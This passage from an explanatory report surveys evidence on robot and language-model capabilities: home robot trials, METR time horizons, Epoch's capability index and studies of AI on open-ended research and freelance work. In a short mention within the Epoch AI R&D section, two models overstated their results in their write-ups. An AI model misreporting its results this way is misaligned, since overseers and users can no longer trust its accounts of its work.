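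In the most striking trial, π0.7 folded shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, although all its laundry data came from other robots, mostly small and light ones. It succeeded 80% of the time. Ten expert human operators, who averaged 375 hours of experience controlling robots but had never folded a shirt with these arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time. The people who recorded the training data had tilted the gripper, but the model gripped the cloth from directly above, which suited the larger arms. A policy that only replayed recorded movements could not have changed its grip in this way.

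Variety in the training data mattered here too. When the researchers removed the most varied 20% of their robot data and retrained the model, its success on short new tasks fell substantially. Removing a random 20% reduced it much less. They admit that in a dataset this large it is hard to tell which tasks are truly unseen. For instance, the robot had never practised with an air fryer, but similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in other groups' data.

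In the largest home test so far, Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area in September 2026 and had its humanoid robots, running the Helix 2.5 model, tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%), according to *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), by the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. Chance could plausibly shift that rate by about five percentage points either way, or somewhat more because trials in the same home are not fully independent.

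Tencent's technology news service, 腾讯科技, reports in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* that Figure gave no partial credit and counted any safety intervention by a person as a failure. To tidy a living room, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys. If its errors were independent, a 56% success rate would mean it handled each toy correctly about 96% of the time. The result is therefore not necessarily worse than π0.5's, which was scored on a more generous scale.

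Figure also tested a control model with the same design and the same examples of the three chores, but without the earlier training on Figure's large collection of recordings of human behaviour. It succeeded only 9% of the time. Both models had learnt the chores in other places, so the test measured whether they could do known chores in new rooms with new objects, not whether they could do a chore they had never learnt. Figure's chief executive posted four hours of footage (Adcock, 2026), far more than the usual highlight reel, but all 420 trials would fit into it only if they averaged 34 seconds or less.

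Even the success rates on familiar tasks are low for household use. A robot that does twenty small jobs a day and succeeds at 95% of them will fail about once a day.

### Robots at work in 2026

Judging robots by what customers can buy requires knowing who controls them. In San Francisco, selected applicants can book humanoid robots from the start-up Tau Robotics to vacuum and do other chores for $30 an hour. The company usually sends two robots, and a person at a central location steers each one with some help from AI, as Maxam (2026) reports in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*. Watching the robots work shows that their arms and hands can do the job, but not whether a policy could control them. If each robot needs its own operator, a two-robot booking also brings in only $15 per operator-hour, before any other costs. CBS News, in *Are humanoid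 robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, found that start-ups were only beginning to test humanoids in homes, and the experts it consulted expected wider adoption to take years.

Commercial robots have spread further where the work is narrower. Robot.com, known for delivery robots, launched a wheeled humanoid called R-noid in June 2026. *Delivery robot startup Robot.com bets its next act on wheeled humanoids* (Popa, 2026) reports that it packs orders and loads boxes, and runs on Physical Intelligence's AI. The Chinese trade publication 智东西, in *联手Physical Intelligence，美国配送机器人创企进军人形机器人* (2026), reports that nearly 40 were in commercial use at about a dozen customers. One loads food into delivery robots at a golf course in New York. Robot.com presents the machine as a practical tool for repetitive work, not as a general assistant for homes and factories. These deployments usefully extend the factory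 end of the distribution into restaurants and warehouses, but they don't reach the middle.

Physical Intelligence works similarly with its other partners. It offers customers a general model that they adapt to their own application by uploading data and training it further (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). As the Toyota results would suggest, customers need less data when they start from the general model, but they still need some. In October 2026 the company was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $20 billion and had no revenue yet. Dina's *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (2026) quotes the company's own assessment that "real-world robotic applications are not easy".

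Manufacturers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, up 45%, according to a Counterpoint Research estimate cited by the trade site HumanoidMegaHub in *The global humanoid robot index*. Theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth. Some of the work there may be largely rehearsed, such as greeting visitors or performing a routine, so shipments are a poor measure of how much manual work the robots can do. Carmakers and logistics firms are also testing humanoids, as n-tv reported in *Humanoide Roboter* (2026), but testing them is not the same as relying on them in production.

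### Brooks on dexterity

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that the present approach to training humanoid robots will not make them dexterous, despite the money going into it. Brooks spent decades at MIT and co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He mainly criticizes the plan to teach robots by showing them videos of people doing tasks. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors (Loizos, 2025, *Famed roboticist says humanoid robot bubble is doomed to burst*), and video doesn't record what they sense. For example, a video of fingers closing on an egg doesn't show how hard they press.

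Figure's control experiment and the π0.7 results both count against the strongest version of this argument. In Figure's experiment, training on recordings of human behaviour raised success in new homes from 9% to 56%, so robots can learn a good deal from such data. π0.7 operates an espresso machine, peels vegetables and folds boxes with simple two-fingered grippers, using camera images and joint positions but no touch data. Brooks seems to have underestimated how much handling a robot can learn to do by sight.

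But most of this evidence comes from tests in new places, while Brooks's argument is about difficult handling. Training in more homes helps a robot find and pick up a toy in an unfamiliar living room, but it may not help the robot fasten a button or feel for keys at the bottom of a bag. None of the home trials included such tasks. Toys, towels and bedding are also fairly easy to handle, since squeezing them too hard does no harm. Figure itself appears to think touch matters, because it put tactile sensors in the fingertips of its latest robot. A fair test would compare the same robot with and without those sensors on tasks where it can't see what it is handling or has to use the right amount of force.

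Brooks also predicted that the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Scientific American quotes that forecast along with his advice to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot, because it might fall. Keeping that distance is easy at a stage show but nearly impossible in a kitchen. The deployments of 2026 don't refute his forecast, because a service can have paying customers without being profitable. According to Fortune (2025), he thinks the successful "humanoids" of 15 years from now will have wheels, as R-noid already does, and perhaps several arms.

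### Which changes still break robots

Changes in appearance now hurt performance the least. In a June 2026 comparison on LIBERO-Plus, *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that new lighting lowered π0.5's success rate by only 0.8 percentage points. The paper's own model did no worse when someone reworded the instruction, because a separate planner turned each request into simple steps for the part that controls the arm. A new room still lowers performance, but much less if the robot has trained in many others.

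Changes in position are harder. The same model struggled when objects were outside the range of positions in its training data, because it could not adapt its movements far enough. *ΔWAM* succeeded with new starting poses but did not solve large rearrangements of objects or changes in the camera's viewpoint. These are failures to adjust a known movement, and they matter in homes because people rarely put things back in exactly the same place.

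Real homes add problems that the simulated tests leave out. Black and colleagues found that π0.5 had persistent trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and with cabinets that were physically hard to open. When it wiped up a spill, the robot's arm sometimes hid the spill from the camera. It also sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away. As the number of training locations increased, it improved faster at handling new examples of familiar kinds of object than at handling unfamiliar kinds.

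π0.7 cannot do long, unfamiliar tasks without help. Ai and colleagues write that just asking it to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer would not work, although the robot can pick up a sweet potato and open the appliance. It did much better when a person talked it through the job one step at a time. The researchers then used those spoken instructions to train the part of the system that chooses subtasks, without recording any new arm movements. Afterwards the robot did the tasks alone about as well as it had with spoken instructions, so what it had lacked was mostly the order of the steps rather than the movements.

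## Benchmark statistics and task length

Language models are much easier to test in bulk than robots, and researchers have given many of them the same benchmarks, so they can check whether a model's results on some tasks predict its results on others. On average they do, which is the best statistical evidence that inference from tested tasks to untested ones can work. Some researchers put every model and benchmark on a single scale of ability, while METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete.

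### One scale for many benchmarks

Benchmarks go out of date quickly. A test hard enough to separate the models of 2026 would give those of 2022 scores near zero, and a test that suited the older models gives the newer ones close to 100%. Ho and colleagues' *Rosetta Stone* paper gets round this with a form of item response theory that treats each benchmark like a single exam question:

expected score = logistic(slope × (ability − difficulty))

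A program searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores.

No model has to take every benchmark. Suppose an old model has taken only benchmark A and scored 50%, and the newest model has taken only benchmark B and scored 88%. A third model, released between them, scored 88% on A and 12% on B. With all slopes equal to 1, B is four units harder than A, and the newest model is six units more able than the old one. If the third model then scores 27% on a new benchmark, C, C must be three units harder than A. The formula then predicts that the newest model will score about 95% on C.

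This is the safe kind of interpolation, because the models' own scores determine which benchmark lies between the others. It still requires running at least one model on C.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the results as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its units are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index isn't tied to any outside measure, such as human working time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that this lets the index combine many benchmarks but makes a score harder to interpret.

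### How much one number explains

In 2024, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found that a single factor, which they interpreted as general capability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in open language models' scores on standard benchmarks. Two more factors, which mostly reflected reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%. Greg Burnham of Epoch later found a second pattern in newer models' scores. Some models, especially Anthropic's, were better at working as agents than their general ability would suggest, and worse at tasks involving images.

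A figure like 80% depends heavily on which models the researchers include. Suppose that, across several years of models, general ability has a variance of 16 and benchmark-specific strengths add a variance of 4. General ability then explains 80% of the total variance. Among the leading models of a single year, general ability might have a variance of only 1. If the benchmark-specific variance is still 4, general ability explains just 20%. A single scale can therefore work very well for comparing a 2026 model with a 2023 one but be of little use for choosing between two current ones.

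The single scale also describes average scores over hundreds of questions, and most benchmarks consist of verifiable tasks. Strong correlations among benchmark scores are good evidence about performance on other verifiable tasks, but they can't show whether a model's position on the scale predicts its performance on work that no benchmark includes.

### From human time to a time horizon

METR bases its scale on the time a skilled person needs for a task. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, and Nguyen and Fithian add details about the data.

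1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can mark as passed or failed. The version in use for most of 2026 has 228 of them.
2. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt the tasks against the clock, typically with around four attempts per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. For 29% of the tasks it had too few valid successes and used an expert's value instead.
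3. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers check for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve to the agent's results, in which the log-odds of success fall by the same amount each time the human time doubles:

log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(human time)

5. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to METR figures quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. These two points give a b of about 0.56. The curve predicts that GPT-5 would succeed at about 36% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, and at 13% of tasks ten times as long.

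A horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent runs. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because METR counts only work that people couldn't easily split into independent pieces.

The people in step 2 also start each task without background knowledge, as a new employee or a freelance contractor would. Someone who already knows the project may be much faster. If they need a quarter of the time, an eight-hour horizon corresponds to two hours of their work.

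### The trend

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the best models of the time succeeded at almost every task that took people less than four minutes, but at under 10% of those that took more than about four hours. The longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

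In January 2026 METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks and moved its tests to new software. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* left the long-run doubling time at seven months, but its estimate fell from 165 days to 131 for the period since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for the period since 2024. Much of this came from remeasuring old models. The estimated time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes. METR thought the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. So even a smooth trend depends partly on which tasks are in the set.

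The latest update came on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities models need for AI research were improving fast and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

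Progress on software tasks has been fast by any of these estimates. Horizons that double every 131 days grow about sevenfold in a year, and even doubling every seven months more than triples them. A smooth trend is some evidence for the forecast version of the argument from the ends, since tasks that were too long for one generation of models have repeatedly become routine for a later one. But the trend describes average performance on tasks ordered by length.

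### Equal multiples are not equal steps

METR's curve assumes that doubling the time a task takes a human always adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by reanalysing METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line relating difficulty to task length with a flexible one, shared by all the systems, that could become steeper or flatter at any length. The fitted line was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a typical half-hour task in METR's collection is hardly more difficult for an AI system than a typical two-minute one.

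Their example compares a system whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 with one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both increases are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart, but the first is much easier. If a system succeeds at 50% of three-minute tasks and 46% of thirty-minute ones, improving by four percentage points on the longer tasks is enough to multiply its horizon by ten. With a curve as steep as GPT-5's, the same multiple would require raising success from 13% to 50% on tasks ten times as long as the horizon.

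The flat stretch mainly affects the estimates for six older systems from the GPT-4 period, which have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Correcting for it barely changes the curves for the strongest recent systems.

Nguyen and Fithian's results also partly support METR's chart. Their method gives each system an ability score as well as a time horizon, and after rescaling, the ability scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's straight line seems to have tracked general software ability very well, even where the horizon's length in minutes was misleading.

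Gregory Lewis (2026) makes a broader version of the same complaint in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming wherever it starts, but nobody has a measure of AI capability with this property. A small increase in a benchmark score can reflect a large increase in capability, or the reverse. We can use such scores to rank models, but not to say that one release was twice as big an advance as another.

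To test how well task length predicts results on untested tasks, Nguyen and Fithian hid whole families of related tasks, fitted their curves to the rest and predicted the results on the hidden ones. Their two versions beat the straight line on all twelve measures of accuracy, and they judge human time to be a strong predictor of difficulty across the whole collection. This is a direct and fairly successful test of interpolation. But for tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes, a user can infer very little from the length about whether the system can do them.

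Their method also couldn't have found a peak in difficulty at middle lengths, because it required the difficulty curve never to fall as tasks got longer. If ten-minute tasks were harder for AI systems than half-hour ones, the curve could only show a flat stretch there. Difficulty may really be constant across the flat stretch they found, but it could also have a small peak there.

### Where the failures fall

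If an agent's chance of failing were constant throughout a task, its 80% horizon would be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For GPT-5 that would be 44 minutes. METR's figure is 25 minutes, or 0.18 times the 50% horizon, which is lower than the ratio of 0.25 that Ord found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The table compares METR's curve for GPT-5 with the constant-hazard prediction.

| Human time | Success on METR's curve | Success with a constant hazard |
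|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% | 97% |
| 25 minutes | 80% | 88% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 9 hours | 25% | 6% |

On METR's curve, GPT-5 fails more short tasks than a constant hazard would predict and completes more long ones. Some short tasks probably contain an obstacle the agent can't get past, and some long ones contain none, as Zhao's argument about unequal difficulty would suggest.

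METR's results for individual tasks support this explanation. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an even chance of success, only about 3% of tasks would have the same result six times in a row. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can therefore succeed almost every time at many two-hour tasks and fail almost every time at many others, rather than having an even chance at each. A user can find out which kind a task is by having the model try it a few times, but not by measuring how long it takes a person.

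However, the 80% horizon is unreliable. METR's curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it can't fit an agent's results on easy and hard tasks separately. As METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) explains, an agent that gets better at very hard tasks can get a lower 80% horizon, because the whole curve becomes flatter. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the published 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short. It expects horizons at higher reliability levels to grow at a similar rate, because the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar.

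### Too few long tasks

The estimates are weakest for the longest tasks, which matter most for current models. METR's January collection had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. Few firms could easily pay several experts to spend a week each on the same problem just to time them.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) illustrates the resulting uncertainty with METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a 50% horizon of about 12 hours with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra adds that the model solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four reliably. When an agent succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the fitted success curve crosses 50% near or beyond the end of the data, so the horizon has to be extrapolated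 from easier tasks.

Small choices in the analysis also start to matter. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the fitting procedure lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones. In May 2026, METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do.

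The new, longer tasks in the November update should help, but Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising in a straight line with task length beyond the roughly 30 hours their data covered. There could easily be another flat stretch or a steep one.

Human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to account for small numbers of attempts, guessed times and human failures. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, since a task that half the people fail is harder than the successful times suggest. If all the human times were off by the typical difference between people, every horizon would move up or down by a factor of 2.3.

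The doubling time, by contrast, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. We would expect this from errors that affect all tasks alike. If every horizon is really 2.3 times longer than it appears, an apparent rise from one hour to two is a rise from 2.3 hours to 4.6, which is still one doubling.

METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this. If so, the times for the hard tasks would be too short compared with those for the easy tasks, and the true growth in horizons would be faster than METR reports.

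### Other kinds of work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) applied the method to benchmarks from other fields. Horizons in software, competition mathematics and scientific questions ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar pace. A model with a 90-minute horizon in programming would therefore have a horizon of only a minute or two for tasks on websites.

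A factor of 40 to 100 is between five and seven doublings, so at four months per doubling, screen work was roughly two years behind software. Inferring in 2025 that a good programming agent could also fill in web forms would have been badly wrong at the time, though it might have been a decent forecast. The lag varies across domains. METR estimated that Tesla's driver-assistance software was improving by only about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months.

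In some fields, a time horizon is not a meaningful measure. Models could answer questions about hour-long videos more than half the time, but a video's length was a poor predictor of success. A question about an hour-long film may depend on a single scene. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues, which used thousands of workers' evaluations of AI on ordinary job tasks and found that human time predicted success poorly there too. They note that a single scale of difficulty might still fit such tasks if it were based on something other than length.

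Progress may also be less general than the software trend suggests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have deliberately trained models in these fields, where a program can check the answers. A fourth measure, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems without external tools, showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

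The largest reported gap is between benchmarks and companies' own work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style horizons with data that OpenAI and Google released on their staff's use of AI. Naam converts each model's score on Epoch's index into an expected 80% time horizon, which is 33 times longer than the horizon OpenAI found in its internal work and 41 times longer than Google's. For the best public models on 1 September 2026, the expected horizon was 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

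These ratios depend on a series of uncertain conversions, and they use the 80% horizon, the less reliable of the two. Some of the internal tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. But even if METR's 80% horizons were ten times too long, a threefold gap would remain. At least some of that gap probably comes from differences in the work itself, since METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, and research inside a company often has neither.

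### Using the scale

The scale is most useful for deciding what to give an agent when the task resembles METR's. Such a task is a self-contained piece of software or machine-learning work, has full instructions and an automatic check, and would take a person between half an hour and about 16 hours. Within that range, a model's time horizon gives a reasonable estimate of how many such tasks it will complete. Epoch's index is similarly useful for a new benchmark in mathematics, science or programming, once a few models have taken it. In both cases the second premise of the argument from the ends holds fairly well, because the ordering comes from machine performance or from a human measure that researchers have checked against machine performance.

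The same numbers are a poor basis for trusting a model with one particular task, since a model can consistently succeed at one task and consistently fail at another of the same length. They are an even weaker basis for trusting it with work that has no automatic check. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

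## Tests on open-ended work

For language-model agents, the easy ends of the task distribution are short everyday requests, such as rewording an email or explaining a gas bill, and long verifiable tasks, such as competition mathematics or code that must pass tests. The middle is ordinary professional work, much of which consists of judgement tasks. For example, a museum director might ask a consultant why fewer families are visiting. The director doesn't specify what a good answer would look like, the staff know many relevant facts that aren't written down, and nobody will know for a year whether the advice was right.

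Short requests are easy because they need little context, and users can tell immediately whether the reply is good enough. A checkable problem may take days, but its statement contains everything the agent needs, and the agent can test its attempts as it works. The museum question depends on context it doesn't include, and neither the user nor the agent can readily check an answer.

### Training on what a program can check

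Reinforcement learning requires developers to tell success from failure many times over. If a program grades one attempt per second, a single computer can grade a million attempts in under twelve days. If an expert needs half an hour to judge each consultant's report, grading a million reports takes 500,000 hours, or a year's work for 250 people. The experts will also disagree, so training will sometimes reward the wrong thing. According to Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

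Feedback on short requests comes instead from people, who can decide in seconds which of two replies they prefer. Developers have collected a great many of these preferences, so feedback is plentiful at both ends of the task distribution and scarce in the middle. That alone could make a model perform well at the ends and poorly in the middle, even if the middle tasks were no harder.

Work can also pass an automatic check and still fall short of what the job requires. In March 2026 METR asked the maintainers of open-source projects to review code that AI agents had written and that had passed a standard benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of it. Training against tests alone doesn't teach a model to write code that other programmers can read.

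None of this determines how wide the gap should be. Some of what a model learns from checkable problems, such as noticing a mistake and backing out of it, is useful everywhere. Developers can also have a second model grade reports against a checklist, which is fast but only as good as the grader's judgement. Researchers have only recently begun to test directly how much of what a model learns on checkable problems carries over to open-ended work.

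### Newman's argument about projects

A model might do every task in a job well and still fail at the job. Steve Newman, a software engineer whose start-up Writely became Google Docs, argued this in *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, published in Second Thoughts in late 2025. When Newman finishes one piece of a large program, he has also learnt something about the problem or found a handy way to test that kind of code. Twenty such small lessons may eventually lead him to rethink the whole design. If a separate agent does each piece and then loses its memory, the lessons are lost. Agents can leave notes for each other, but they have to recognise which details will matter later.

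Newman compares two projects of his own. Three people built the first version of Writely in about four months, or one person-year of work. They could keep the whole system in their heads, and they fixed problems as they came up. His next company, Scalyr, spent about 100 person-years on a system for analysing computer logs. There he had to review a month of faults and find a single change that would prevent a whole category of them. When the largest customer left, the team spent months working out that its real advantage was processing large volumes of data quickly and cheaply, which had been a minor detail of the original product. The team then planned several years of work around that advantage. Newman thinks he could never have done this in 2005, and that the habits that suited Writely would often have got in the way.

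Newman was replying to a common forecast that an agent able to plan and correct its errors over a month-long project could do the same on a project of any size. This forecast is an instance of the third premise, with the month-long project as the part and the larger project as the whole. The experiments on lengthened tasks lend Newman some support, since planning errors were the most common failure, but his own evidence comes from two projects led by one engineer.

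A reader who researches language models raised a good objection in the comments. The average project in that field lasts three or four months, even major ones rarely take more than nine, and the large ones divide up well. AI research may therefore be unusually easy to automate, and this reader expected models to handle medium-sized research projects by 2028. If so, Newman could be right about large software systems but wrong about AI research, the field that matters most for the pace of AI progress.

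### Judging ideas

METR's update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. That task was probably Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of rated arguments that METR (2026) had also used in September to test Claude Opus 5.5.

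Designing an evaluation is a fair example of a task from the middle of the distribution. The goal is vague, a good design depends on knowing what the researchers have already tried, and flaws in the design may not show until someone runs it. But "useful to METR" is a demanding standard, and plenty of proposals from human outsiders would probably fail it too. The models are also improving. In METR's terms, their designs were "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and newer models such as Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar". The bar must be lower than usefulness, since none of the designs was useful. Such a coarse scale makes it hard to tell how fast the models are improving, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

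METR had seen similar weaknesses earlier in the year. In June, Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that every public model METR had tried had failed, but on a more open-ended research task METR observed it making poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. Its predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, had found four of the five key insights needed to solve an unpublished machine-learning problem. Claude Opus 4.6 had found two, and METR thought that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find four. But Mythos Preview also judged the quality of its ideas badly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions, according to *METR*, a web profile of the organisation.

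So the model produced most of the right ideas but could not reliably identify which ones were right. That is a much narrower weakness than a lack of creativity, and a person who knows the field can often make up for it.

### Whole pieces of research

Epoch AI tested invention directly in October 2026, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* It asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and paid for thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew of the human method, so their results don't show how well they can invent.

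This test is especially informative because the goal was open-ended but the result was a number, so a fussy judge can't explain the low scores. But it covers only one problem, and the human method was a hard target. Researchers try many training methods, most of which fail, and Epoch chose one that had worked. A randomly chosen human team with the same budget might also have fallen well short of it.

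In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers were unpublished. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but both fit what we would expect from METR's tests, which is that the engineering would be competent but experts would not accept the research.

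Companies' own records cover far more tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's figures for November. Without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a model after training. That last figure is hard to reconcile with the view that weak judgement explains all the failures, because writing code is supposed to be at an easy end of the distribution. But code inside a large company's systems depends on much that no test suite or set of instructions contains, so it may belong in the middle. Progress on this work also seems to be slower than on benchmarks. Naam estimates that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and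 October than extrapolations from METR's chart implied.

### Work that people pay for

The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken a person more than eleven hours. Each agent got the client's brief and files. Human evaluators compared its work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it.

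In the first round the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects, or six out of 240. Those agents are now more than a year old, so the score is a baseline rather than an estimate of current ability. The low score also had causes other than weak judgement. Some agents delivered corrupt files or videos that stopped far too early, and many projects required them to inspect drawings, sound or three-dimensional models, which language models do much less well than text. Even so, agents that could already write working programs for an hour or more at a time could complete almost none of these freelance projects acceptably without supervision, so inferring skill at freelance work from skill at programming would have been a serious mistake in 2025.

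*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (April 2026), by Matthias Mertens and colleagues, found much more success in the middle. The title contrasts two ways automation might spread. In a crashing wave, AI goes quickly from failing to succeeding at one narrow set of tasks and then moves on to the next, while in a rising tide it gets gradually better at nearly everything. The researchers took more than 3,000 text-based tasks from the US government's descriptions of occupations, had models attempt them, and collected more than 17,000 judgements from people who do those jobs. On tasks that would take a person three or four hours, success rose from about 50% for the models of mid-2024 to about 65% for those of autumn 2025.

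The improvement appears to be broad, which supports inferring general capability from success at the ends of the task distribution. Performance did not drop sharply between the tasks at which models excel and the ones that nobody had tested. But 65% is far from mastery, and improvement was slow compared with software, where time horizons grew several-fold over the same period.

The gap between 65% and 2.5% mostly comes from what the two studies asked for. Mertens and colleagues used text tasks already written as self-contained requests, and counted minimally sufficient work as a success. The Remote Labor Index used whole commissions, often with visual files, and held them to a professional standard. Writing a self-contained request is part of the job. Someone at the museum has to decide that the question is about ticket prices and not the café, and collect the figures, before a model can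 draft an analysis that a worker would mark as adequate.

### Developers with and without AI

Other research measures how much AI speeds up people's work. METR ran the best-known trial in early 2025, with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI tools. As Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak (2026) recount in *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems*, tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to save time. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

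That trial tested one group of experts, working on code they knew very well, with tools that are now nearly two years old, but people often cite it as if it described AI coding in general. METR began a larger study in late 2025, and the raw results pointed the other way. Developers from the first trial finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, though both estimates were uncertain enough to be compatible with no effect.

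The true gain was probably larger. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed that work up and didn't want to do it without AI. The trial therefore lost the tasks on which AI helped most. Many developers had also started running several agents at once, so the time spent on any one task was no longer very informative. METR concluded that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial could no longer measure by how much.

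The newest design avoids the selection problem by giving everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot, gave participants eight hours of working time to make a model-training script run faster, and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times between two models from the same year. This speed-up is relative to Opus 4.6, not to people working unaided, whom both groups may have beaten easily. But the task was checkable, since anyone can time a script.

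Speeding up tasks also doesn't necessarily raise the value of the work by the same factor because, as Salman and colleagues point out, workers may shift towards tasks that AI has made faster. A programmer who can now write a test tool in ten minutes instead of five hours is thirty times faster at that task, but may never have bothered to build the tool before.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

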